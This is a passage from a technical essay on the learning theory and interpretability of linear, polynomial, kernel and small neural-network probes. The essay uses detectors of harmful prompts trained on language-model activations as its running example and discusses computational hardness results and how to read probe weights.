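with one weight for each of the m training examples instead of one for each monomial.

The kernel trick doesn't speed up polynomial regression. Kalai and colleagues note that a support vector machine, a standard kernel method, could do essentially the same fit, but their proof still requires about as many examples as there are monomials. A speedup would require a reason why fewer examples are enough.

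Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, found one by limiting the size of the coefficients instead of their number. They assume nothing about the distribution except that inputs have length at most 1, and they hold the learner to the same standard as Ben-David and Simon, the best halfspace at margin γ. Their kernel is

K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − ½ x·x′).

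The kernel equals 2 for two identical unit vectors, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2/3 for opposite unit vectors. It expands as the geometric series 1 + ½(x·x′) + ¼(x·x′)² + …, so its features include monomials of every degree, with those of degree j scaled by 2^(−j/2).

The next step is to replace the hard threshold at w·x = 0 with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−4L·w·x)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 and is steeper for larger L. The curve's value is the detector's probability that the concept is present. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, L = 13.2 brings the curve within 0.005 of the hard threshold at every point that clears the margin. Points nearer the hyperplane don't matter, because the comparison already counts them as mistakes.

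The kernel machine's class of functions contains something close to this curve. A power series β₀ + β₁a + β₂a² + … can approximate the curve for all a between −1 and 1. If we substitute w·x for a, each power (w·x)ʲ becomes a weighted sum of monomials of degree j, so the whole series is a linear function of the kernel's features. Since the features of degree j are scaled down, their weights must be larger to compensate, and the squared length of the weight vector is at most the sum of βⱼ²·2ʲ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there is a series within ε of the curve whose sum is at most B, a number exponential in L·log(L/ε).

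The learner can then minimize the average absolute error over all functions whose squared length is at most B. This problem is convex, with m unknowns, and the allowed functions include a close approximation to every softened halfspace. The learner needs on the order of B/ε² examples, regardless of the dimension d. For L = 13.2 and ε = 0.01, the formula for B gives a number with more than 300 digits. The bound is far from tight, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend choosing B in practice by trying several values on held-out data.

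The kernel method's running time is roughly 2^Õ(1/γ) times a polynomial in d and 1/ε, where γ is the margin and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ben-David and Simon's proper algorithm takes about (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the margin squares the exponential factor in the kernel method's running time, but raises the one in the proper algorithm's to the fourth power.

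The kernel method is faster but needs far more data. About 1/(γ²ε²) examples contain enough information to learn a halfspace with margin γ, which is a million for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The number the kernel method needs grows exponentially in 1/γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their paper on margins, attribute this to solving a convex problem over an expanded set of features. The larger class makes the search easy, but the learner needs more examples to rule out the extra functions that fit the sample by chance.

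### Is an improper learner as good?

In the open-problem statement *The Complexity of Improperly Learning Large Margin Halfspaces*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan call improper learning "just as useful for the purpose of learning good classifiers", so they set aside the hardness results for proper learning as irrelevant to their aim. This is hard to dispute for prediction. Someone who only wants to know whether a prompt is harmful does not need the weight vector of a halfspace, and can measure the error of a kernel machine on fresh prompts as easily as that of a linear probe.

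However, the two kinds of detector differ in how much computation they need, which matters because a monitor may have to run on every prompt. A linear probe with d = 4,096 needs about 4,096 multiplications. A dense cubic polynomial needs at least 11.5 billion. A kernel machine that gives weight to all 86,800 training prompts in WildGuardMix, the safety dataset that Oldfield and colleagues used, needs about 356 million. In their paper on proper learning, Diakonikolas and colleagues accept that an improper hypothesis is sufficient for prediction but list its evaluation time and storage as disadvantages. Tikhonov and Vasilyan add that polynomial boundaries have drawbacks when an adversary perturbs the input.

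### What people train instead

The flexible detectors that researchers train on activations are much smaller than the theorems require. Even a dense quadratic polynomial would have nearly a hundred coefficients for every training prompt in WildGuardMix, enough to fit almost any set of labels. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by writing the part of degree j as a sum of R terms of the form λ(u·x)ʲ, each with its own weight λ and vector u. With R = 64 and d = 4,096, each degree takes about 262,000 parameters. They start from a trained linear probe and add one degree at a time, holding the earlier terms fixed. But because they have to fit the vectors u as well as the weights, the problem is no longer convex, and the proof for polynomial regression doesn't cover it.

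MLP probes, like polynomials, are used in the hope that a larger class will contain a good detector that is easier to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues use one as a higher-capacity version of the linear probe that reads the same layer and token. With their hidden width of 256, it would have about 1.05 million parameters at d = 4,096. If the hidden units compute max(0, z), the class contains every halfspace, because two units can reproduce a linear probe's score as w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x). The best network of this kind is therefore at least as accurate as the best halfspace. However, gradient descent, which trains the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to lower the error on some examples, can end far from the best weights.

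Theorists have proved weaker guarantees for such training. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, studied networks with one hidden layer, fixed random output weights and a fresh example at each step. They proved that, for a broad class of input distributions, training reaches an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound is mainly the sum of OPT/γ and the fraction of points within γ of the best hyperplane. For log-concave data scaled to have the same variance in every direction, that fraction is at most 2γ, so setting γ = √OPT makes both terms of order √OPT. If the best halfspace errs on 1% of inputs, √OPT is 10%, before constants. The bound is the same for any number of hidden units.

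In practice MLP probes often work well, and their accuracy can be measured on fresh data without a theorem. The missing guarantee matters more when a probe does badly. Suppose polynomial regression, run with ε = 0.05 on data that met its assumptions, returned a detector that errs 30% of the time. The detector's error is at most OPT + ε, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that every halfspace errs at least 25% of the time. The auditor could not conclude this from an MLP probe with the same error. Even under the assumptions of Frei and colleagues, and ignoring constants and logarithms, some halfspace could err only 9% of the time.

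## Does a more flexible detector always avoid the difficulty?

A more flexible detector does not always avoid the difficulty. The guarantee for polynomial regression depends on the distribution of the inputs. On arbitrary data, a good polynomial of any fixed degree can be as hard to find as a good halfspace, and if certain cryptographic problems are hard, so can a good detector of any other kind. Gaussian inputs make the task easier, but some difficulty remains for both proper and improper learners.

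### Polynomials on arbitrary data

Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, proved the first result of this kind. Even if some halfspace is right on 99% of the data, it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 PTF that is right on 51%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues extended this to every fixed degree. Their theorem is that for any constant δ > 0 and any constant degree k, given a set of points labeled −1 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide which of these holds:

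- some halfspace classifies at least a 1 − δ fraction of the points correctly;
- every PTF of degree k classifies at most a 1/2 + δ fraction correctly.

For a fixed ε, polynomial regression outputs a PTF of fixed degree, so the theorem applies to it. The hard data from the dictatorship test show how it fails. The best halfspace for these data depends on a single coordinate, which is ±10⁻⁸ on the 99% of points where it is clean and an ordinary random number on the rest. To bring the clean scores to ±1, we have to multiply them by 10⁸. The noisy scores then miss their labels by about 80 million, which raises the average distance between score and label to about 800,000. The zero polynomial is useless as a classifier, but its average distance is only 1. Because regression minimizes this distance, it rejects the excellent halfspace.

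Going from degree 2 to every degree required a new test. At degree 5, the polynomial yᵢ³ · (the sum of the other coordinates' squares) also passes the old test, because yᵢ³ has the same sign as yᵢ. Like a halfspace that passes, this polynomial singles out a coordinate, but that coordinate appears cubed. The technique that forces neighboring vertices to agree works only for coordinates that appear linearly.

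Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore test 10k vertices at once, each with its own block of coordinates. All the clean coordinates in a block share a random shift, and the shifts sum to zero across the blocks. The label adds the same tiny amount, ±η, to every clean coordinate. A halfspace that adds up one coordinate from each block cancels the shifts and recovers the label. A polynomial must also cancel the shifts, and if its degree is far below the number of blocks, it can do so only with terms that are linear in some block.

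Matching the best quadratic detector instead would be no easier for an auditor. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can find a degree-k PTF with 51% accuracy whenever one with 99% exists. The conjecture concerns a version of Label Cover in which the label at one end of an edge determines the label at the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a nearly perfect labeling from puzzles in which every labeling fails on almost all edges.

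Combining several polynomials doesn't help either, because the theorem of Bhattacharyya and colleagues also holds for any function of a constant number of degree-k PTFs, such as a majority vote of five quadratic detectors. The theorem does not cover a kernel machine whose features include monomials of every degree, or a neural network whose size grows with the data.

### Any detector on arbitrary data

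Hardness proofs for these richer outputs need a different kind of data, one that makes the learner fail on fresh examples whatever rule it returns. The difficulty can't lie in fitting the training examples, because a lookup table can fit any list of them.

Coin-toss labels have this property, because no rule can predict them correctly more than half the time. Suppose that no efficient algorithm can distinguish data with such labels from data that some halfspace labels almost perfectly. Then no efficient learner, whatever the form of its output, can do noticeably better than chance on the second kind of data. If one could, we could tell the two kinds apart by running it on any data set and measuring its accuracy on held-out examples.

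Daniely built such data from K-XOR formulas in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*. Each constraint in a formula picks K of n true/false variables, negates some of them and requires an odd number of the results to be true. In a long random formula, even the best assignment satisfies only about half the constraints. Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies all the constraints if one exists, but it fails when even a small fraction of them must be violated. The best known algorithms then need about n^(K/2) constraints to tell a nearly satisfiable formula from a random one. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with n^(c√K·log K) constraints, for some constant c. This is far fewer than n^(K/2) when K is large.

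Under this assumption, for every constant η > 0, no polynomial-time learner achieves an error of 1/2 − 1/dᶜ for any constant c, even if OPT is at most η and every coordinate is 1 or −1. The result also holds with a margin, if the margin may shrink like a power of 1/d. This does not contradict the kernel method of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, because that method takes time exponential in 1/γ. The best efficient algorithm that Daniely cites for arbitrary data beats chance only when OPT is below about log(d)/d, or 0.2% for d = 4,096.

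Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached nearly the same conclusion from problems about lattices. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and a typical problem is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. The construction has three steps:

1. Generate points that follow a normal distribution in every direction except a hidden direction w. Along w, put the positive examples in thin, evenly spaced layers and the negative examples in layers halfway between them. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these points from purely Gaussian ones with coin-toss labels.
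2. Take a polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighboring layers. It labels the central layers correctly, and the outer layers contain so few points that ignoring them costs little.
3. Replace each point with the list of its monomials. The polynomial is linear in these monomials, so it is now a halfspace with a very low error.

The learner in this construction already has the expanded features that polynomial regression would compute, including every monomial the best detector needs, but it still can't find the right weights.

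### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

P ≠ NP implies that every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs. The K-XOR assumption is stronger because it requires random formulas to be hard. As Daniely notes, Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, it is hard to distinguish nearly satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than half the constraints. This theorem does not settle whether typical random formulas are easy to recognize.

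Tiegel assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, so a fast learner would solve every instance, not just random ones. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply that shortest vectors are hard to approximate within polynomial factors. The formal version also assumes that a related problem takes nearly exponential time.

There is evidence that stronger assumptions are unavoidable. In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if an NP-complete problem could be reduced to improper learning in the usual way, by converting each instance into one data source, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that it never stops growing. A reduction that consulted the learner over a constant number of rounds would be a major breakthrough,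 because it would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. These theorems concern learners that compete with all small circuits, including in the agnostic setting, and such learners also compete with halfspaces.

Applebaum and colleagues could not rule out reductions that adapt over many rounds, so an NP-hardness proof remains possible. However, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) reports that all existing lower bounds for unrestricted outputs rely on cryptographic or average-case assumptions. Hardness is therefore nearly certain for halfspaces and fixed-degree polynomials, and likely but less certain when any detector is allowed.

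### Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs rule out these constructions, but an adversary can still choose the labels. Suppose a concept is present when |v·x| > 0.674 for some unit vector v, which happens for half of all Gaussian inputs. The halfspace v·x > 0.674 detects one of the two outer regions and is right 75% of the time. The average activation vector is zero whether the concept is present or absent, so comparing averages does not reveal v. But the activations vary more along v when the concept is present, so v can be found by comparing the average squared activation along each direction.

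More stripes can hide v from those comparisons too. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis proved in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* that, for every k, at most k + 1 stripes are enough to give every polynomial of degree below k the same average on both labels. Some halfspace is still correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(4k). With ε = 1/(8k), an agnostic learner must do better than chance on these data, so it has to learn something about v.

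This is very hard for a statistical query algorithm, which sees the data only through estimated averages. The stripes give a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε), and the later duality argument in Diakonikolas and colleagues' paper on polynomial regression raised it to d^Ω(1/ε²). More precisely, the algorithm must either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or obtain at least one average to within d^(−Ω(1/ε²)). Estimating an average to within τ from random examples takes about 1/τ² examples, so the second option requires d^Ω(1/ε²) examples.

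Some algorithms are not statistical query algorithms, the standard example being Gaussian elimination. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) covers these as well by using Learning with Errors, the problem of distinguishing linear equations with small errors, taken modulo a whole number, from random ones. The paper's labels alternate between 1 and −1 in parallel stripes about ε wide. If Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin tosses, although a halfspace predicts them with an advantage of order ε.

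The resulting exponent is close to 1/(ε²·log d), compared with 1/ε² for polynomial regression. Ignoring constants, these are 48 and 400 for d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05. The theorem also requires ε to be slightly below 1/√(log d). For much smaller ε, the gap between the exponents becomes unimportant.

Neither bound depends on the learner's output, so both apply to proper and improper learners. Tikhonov and Vasilyan found a proper learner whose dependence on d matches that of polynomial regression, so letting the learner output something other than a halfspace saves little time on Gaussian data.

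The hard cases here are less worrying than those for arbitrary data, because OPT is only slightly below 1/2 and so no linear probe would be of much use for the concept. If OPT is small, a weaker guarantee may be enough. Algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε achieve an error of C·OPT + ε for some constant C, although reducing C to exactly 1 is computationally hard.

### Why the tails must be light

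Polynomial regression also works for log-concave inputs, but it can fail if large values are more common. A polynomial steep enough to approximate the jump of a halfspace becomes very large farther out.

*Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (Bun and Steinke, 2014) shows that polynomial approximation can fail when the distribution has heavy tails. Suppose a distribution on the line has density at least a constant times exp(−|x|^γ), for some γ between 0 and 1. Then a bound on a polynomial's average size under this distribution implies a bound on its slope near zero that doesn't depend on its degree. So for some ε > 0, no polynomial of any degree approximates the jump to within ε. The same limit applies in d dimensions if the coordinates are independent and one of them has such a tail.

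The failure is specific to the polynomials. A learner can find the best threshold on a line by trying one between each pair of neighboring examples, whatever the distribution. In this case, using a more flexible detector makes an easy problem impossible for the method to solve.

The boundary is also hard to detect in data. The density exp(−|x|) is log-concave, so polynomials work, but the negative result covers exp(−|x|^0.99). At x = 20 the two differ by a factor of only 1.8, before normalization. The theorem does not give the size of the unavoidable error, so for tails this close to exponential, the error might be too small to matter.

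### Testing the assumption

An auditor who relies on the guarantee needs some way to check the inputs. No finite sample can establish that a distribution is Gaussian, since a distribution on a vast but finite set of points can produce samples that look the same. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a less demanding check in *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2022), which they called testable learning. It pairs the learner with a test that must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

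- if the test accepts the data, the learner's error is at most OPT + ε, whether or not the inputs are Gaussian;
- if the inputs are Gaussian, the test accepts.

For halfspaces, their test compares the inputs' low-degree moments (averages of products of activations) with those of a standard Gaussian. If enough moments match, the inputs are close enough to Gaussian for polynomial regression to work. If the test rejects the inputs, the guarantee is unavailable, but the detector may still be accurate.

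The test and the learner together take time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), so the check is no more practical than the regression itself. For d = 4,096, there are about 12 trillion moments of degree up to four. Checking only means and covariances is feasible but would miss the heavy tails that make polynomial regression fail.

### Small neural networks

An MLP probe avoids the huge list of monomials, but not the worst-case hardness. In a network with one hidden layer of K ReLUs, which are units that compute max(0, z), K halfspaces determine which units are active. For each pattern of active units, the network's score is linear in the input, so a halfspace gives its sign. There are at most 2ᴷ patterns, so the detector is a function of K + 2ᴷ halfspaces, or 11 for K = 3. By the extended theorem of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, for any fixed K it is NP-hard to find such a network with 51% accuracy even if a halfspace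 with 99% accuracy exists.

Fitting real-valued outputs is no easier. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, survey what is known about finding the weights that minimize a ReLU network's squared error. This is NP-hard even for a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum, with no hidden units. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for networks with one hidden layer and one output if the number of inputs and the number of hidden units are both constant. Brand and colleagues extended this result to deeper networks in which each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. Holding only one of the two numbers constant is not enough in general, and a probe with 4,096 inputs has far too many for such algorithms to be usable.

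Larger networks do not avoid the difficulty either, because the results of Daniely and Tiegel cover every detector that runs in polynomial time. In practice, gradient descent finds accurate MLP probes on many data sets, which is evidence that those data sets are not among the hard ones. It may still fail on another concept or model.

The table sets out the main cases. The "margin error" counts points within γ of the hyperplane as mistakes.

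| Assumption on the data | Detector returned | Guarantee sought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some halfspace is perfect | Halfspace | Error ε | Polynomial |
| None | Halfspace or fixed-degree PTF | 51% accuracy if a halfspace has 99% | NP-hard |
| None | Any efficient detector | 51% accuracy if a halfspace has 99% | More than polynomial, if random K-XOR or lattice problems are hard |
| Unit length, margin γ | Halfspace | Best margin error + ε | (1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²), times a polynomial in d |
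| Unit length, margin γ | Kernel machine | Best margin error + ε | 2^Õ(1/γ), times a polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Gaussian | PTF | OPT + ε | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Gaussian | Halfspace | OPT + ε | About the same power of d |
| Gaussian | Any, from statistical queries | OPT + ε | At least d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Gaussian | Halfspace | C·OPT + ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Passes the moment test | PTF | OPT + ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
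| Tails heavier than exponential | PTF from polynomial regression | OPT + ε for every ε | No degree is enough |
| None | MLP probe from gradient descent | No general guarantee | Usually low in practice |

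## What can be read from a direction, a polynomial, a kernel machine and a small neural network?

Someone inspecting a trained detector can see every number in it, but may still be unable to compute the answer to a simple question about it in reasonable time, or may get an answer that no person can understand. How often this happens depends on the detector's form.

### A direction

The score of a linear probe is a sum of d terms wᵢxᵢ, and each term is exactly what one activation contributes. For the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the activation vector (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), the contributions are 2.4, −0.4 and 0.3. The weights are the same for every input, so raising the second activation by 1 always lowers the score by 1. The smallest change that reverses the probe's decision is a step of length |w·x − t|/‖w‖ along the line of w, where t is the decision threshold and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With t =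 1, that is 1.3/2.29, or about 0.57.

People can also compare a direction with another vector using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than chance would typically produce.

Retraining a probe on different subsets of the same data can also change its direction a good deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer at once. They then trained linear probes to predict which insertions would produce the right answer. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions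 each time, and compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine was 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 35° and 33°. An auditor who finds a 30° angle between two models' probes therefore can't conclude that the models differ without checking how much each probe varies when retrained.

Engineers also use a direction for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to a model's activations as the model runs, to make a concept more or less prominent in the output.

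### Why the weights may not show where the concept is

The weight vector of a good probe need not point to where the concept is in the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain recordings, and warned that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place.

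In their simplest example, there is a signal s, which we can take to be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and noise z that has nothing to do with the concept. The two activations are

x₁ = s + z and x₂ = z.

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second activation contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because subtracting it cancels the noise in x₁.

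Suppose z is normally distributed with standard deviation 3. A threshold on x₁ alone is then right 63% of the time and a threshold on x₂ alone 50%, but a threshold on x₁ − x₂ is always right. When s = 1 and z = 5, the activations are 6 and 5, and they contribute 6 and −5 to the score. These contributions correctly explain the probe's score of 1, but they would mislead anyone who took the −5 as evidence that x₂ is high when the concept is absent.

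An irrelevant activation can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two classes form Gaussian clouds whose centers differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Their remedy is to compute the activation pattern, the covariance of each activation with the probe's score. Up to scale, this is Cov(x)w, where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is the probe's weight vector. In the example with s and z, the score has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal. For the standard normal inputs of the learning theorems, Cov(x) is the identity matrix, so the pattern is the same as w. But Haufe and colleagues point out that the channels of real brain recordings are almost always correlated.

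The weights and the pattern also differ greatly in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the patterns of 150 probes and found a median cosine between weights and pattern of 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen (angles of about 73° and 77°). The pattern pointed in almost the same direction (median cosine 0.99) as the mean difference, which is the average activation vector of one class minus that of the other. This is expected in theory, because the two are exactly proportional for a probe fitted by least squares. The pattern also barely changed when they left out different questions.

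The mean difference takes no search to find, only averaging and subtraction. If it were also the best detector, the hardness results would hardly matter in practice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three language models and two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They computed a series of directions

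(C + λI)⁻¹δ,

where δ is the mean difference, C is the covariance matrix within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects fully for correlated noise, as the weights (1, −1) do in the example, while a very large λ gives back the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection by the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The best direction in the series reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. To compare steering, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. At these strengths, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions even closer to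 the mean difference steered better than the probe.

The example with s and z suggests why. Adding (2, 0) to an activation vector with s = −1 changes s to 1 and leaves z alone. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's score by the same amount but also lowers z by 1. In a real model, z may represent something that affects the output.

So someone who says a model "has a direction for" harmfulness could mean either the vector that detects the concept or the pattern that locates it, and these are quite different vectors. A proper learner returns the detecting vector. To compute the pattern, the inspector also needs a sample of activations.

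Other standard explanation methods don't remove the ambiguity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), which calls a variable like x₂ a suppressor, reports that several popular methods, including those based on gradients, return the weight vector when the model is linear. Permutation importance shuffles one activation across inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that this method also assigns importance to the suppressor. In the example above, shuffling x₂ reduces the probe's accuracy from 100% to 59%, because the probe depends on x₂ even though x₂ alone carries no information about the concept. Haufe and colleagues add that nonlinear models have the same problem, so whatever an inspector reads from the more flexible detectors below also describes the detector directly and the concept only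 indirectly.

### A polynomial

Oldfield and colleagues call their polynomial detectors truncated polynomial classifiers. The score is

b + w·x + Q₂(x) + Q₃(x) + Q₄(x) + Q₅(x),

where b is a constant, w·x is an ordinary linear probe and each Qₖ is a sum of 64 terms of the form λ(u·x)ᵏ. For Gemma-3-27B, which has 5,376 activations per layer, this takes about 1.4 million parameters. Using the same vector u in every factor of a term makes the result easier to read. The product x₁x₂x₃ is the same in whichever of six orders we write it, and this form gives all six the same coefficient.

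"Truncated" means an operator can stop after any degree. This works because Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time, which makes each shorter polynomial a usable classifier. When they trained all the terms together, the shorter versions were unreliable. The polynomial can also run as a cascade that converts the score into a probability after each degree and stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. On Gemma, a cascade often performed as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

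The table gives each detector's F1 score on four language models, in percent and averaged over five training runs. The test set, from WildGuardMix, has about 1,700 prompts, and each prompt's activation vector is the average over its tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags). The MLP has about as many parameters as the polynomial. The bilinear probe is a simpler quadratic detector whose score is the squared length of a learned projection of x.

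| Detector | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear probe | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP probe | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on every model, but never by more than 1.35 points. On Qwen it led by only 0.04 points, less than a single test prompt would usually change the score. That lead was 1.85 points on validation prompts drawn from the same collection as the training data, so nearly all of it disappeared on the test set. On Llama, the bilinear probe beat the polynomial with about a quarter as many parameters.

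The polynomial improved more on the linear probe when Oldfield and colleagues tested the Gemma detectors on ToxicChat, a dataset they had not used for training. The linear probe wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, while the polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0%. The polynomial also caught more of the toxic prompts.

Oldfield and colleagues argue that, unlike an MLP, the polynomial is interpretable by construction, because the quadratic part assigns an exact contribution to every pair of activations. For activations i and j, it is

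2(λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ₆₄u₆₄ᵢu₆₄ⱼ)xᵢxⱼ,

where uᵣᵢ is the i-th entry of the r-th vector. They worked this out for a prompt that asks Gemma for instructions for making a nuclear bomb. The polynomial cut off at degree 2 gives it a score of 18.11, which is clearly harmful. The pairs that raised the score most were neuron 4830 with neuron 2483 and neuron 4830 with neuron 4916. Each added about 0.005, or 0.03% of the total.

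There are 14.4 million such pairs, so the explanation is exact but very long, and its largest entries account for almost none of the score. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans". A linear probe for the same model also spreads its score over many unnamed neurons, but its explanation has only 5,376 entries. At degree 3, there are about 26 billion combinations of three different neurons. Oldfield and colleagues suggest allowing only a few interactions, or replacing the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector using a few active features that are often easier to name.

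Could an inspector read the vectors u instead? There are only 64 at each degree, and the terms λ(u·x)ᵏ also add up exactly to the score. In the quadratic part, however, the vectors are not unique. For any nonzero number a,

x₁x₂ = ¼(ax₁ + x₂/a)² − ¼(ax₁ − x₂/a)².

The same detector can therefore have different vectors for each choice of a, and its behavior gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. If an inspector named each vector, the names would partly reflect accidents of training.

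The effect of changing one activation also depends on the others. For the detector −x₁x₂, which fires when two activations have opposite signs, raising x₁ raises the score when x₂ is negative and lowers it when x₂ is positive. An inspector can calculate the effect for any prompt but cannot report a single weight for x₁.

### A kernel machine

The score of a kernel machine is a sum over training examples, in which example i contributes αᵢK(xᵢ, x). These contributions are as exact as the terms wᵢxᵢ of a linear probe, but each belongs to a prompt that a person can read rather than to a numbered neuron. To see why the detector flagged a new prompt, an auditor can list the training prompts that raised its score most and those that lowered it most.

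Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, extended this way of reading a detector to neural networks. Suppose training penalizes the squared size of the weights in the final layer. When training has converged, the penalty exactly balances the pull of the examples, and the final weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features, α₁f₁ + … + αₘfₘ. Here fᵢ is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer computes for example i. A new input with features f then has the score

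α₁(f₁·f) + … + αₘ(fₘ·f),

which has the same form as the score of a kernel machine. The network may have no hidden layers at all, so an inspector can read a linear probe trained with this penalty by examples as well as by coordinates.

One of Yeh and colleagues' image classifiers mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that lowered the antelope score most showed antelopes together with other animals, and were labeled as the other animal. From these images they could see what was wrong with the data, which a map of important pixels would not have revealed.

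The weights αᵢ also help to find wrong labels. With the usual logistic loss, αᵢ is proportional to the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. For an example labelled 1, the weight is therefore 19 times as large at a predicted probability of 0.05 as at 0.95. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, which left a logistic regression with a test accuracy of 55%. Correcting labels in order of the size of αᵢ found the flipped ones about as quickly as influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given example, and gave the highest test accuracy of the methods they compared. For a concept like harmful intent, the same procedure could help an auditor find out how much of a detector's error comes from annotation mistakes.

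A list of influential prompts doesn't show what the prompts have in common. If a question about fertilizer comes out as similar to several requests for bomb-making instructions, the reason could be the chemistry, the phrasing or the intent, and the list would be the same in each case. To tell these apart, an inspector would have to study how the score varies across activation space, for example by finding the directions along which it varies most.

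The list may also be too long to be useful. The kernel 1/(1 − ½ x·x′) of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues equals 2 for identical unit vectors and typically lies between 0.99 and 1.01 for two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If activation vectors were spread out like random ones, each of the 86,800 training prompts in WildGuardMix would contribute about half as much per unit of weight αᵢ as a prompt identical to the new one. The few largest contributions would explain very little of the score. A kernel that falls off quickly with distance would give a shorter list, but the detector would need a close match in the training data for every new prompt.

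### A small neural network

The score of an MLP probe with ReLUs is linear for each pattern of active units. For a given prompt, an inspector can therefore combine the weights of the active units into a single vector and read off exact contributions, as with a linear probe. The vector applies only to prompts that activate the same units. With 256 hidden units, there are up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) patterns, each with its own vector.

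Questions about more than one pattern can be much harder to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to explain the decisions of different classifiers whose inputs are made of 0s and 1s. One of its questions is how few input values would have to change to reverse a decision. Another is how hard it is to find a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are.

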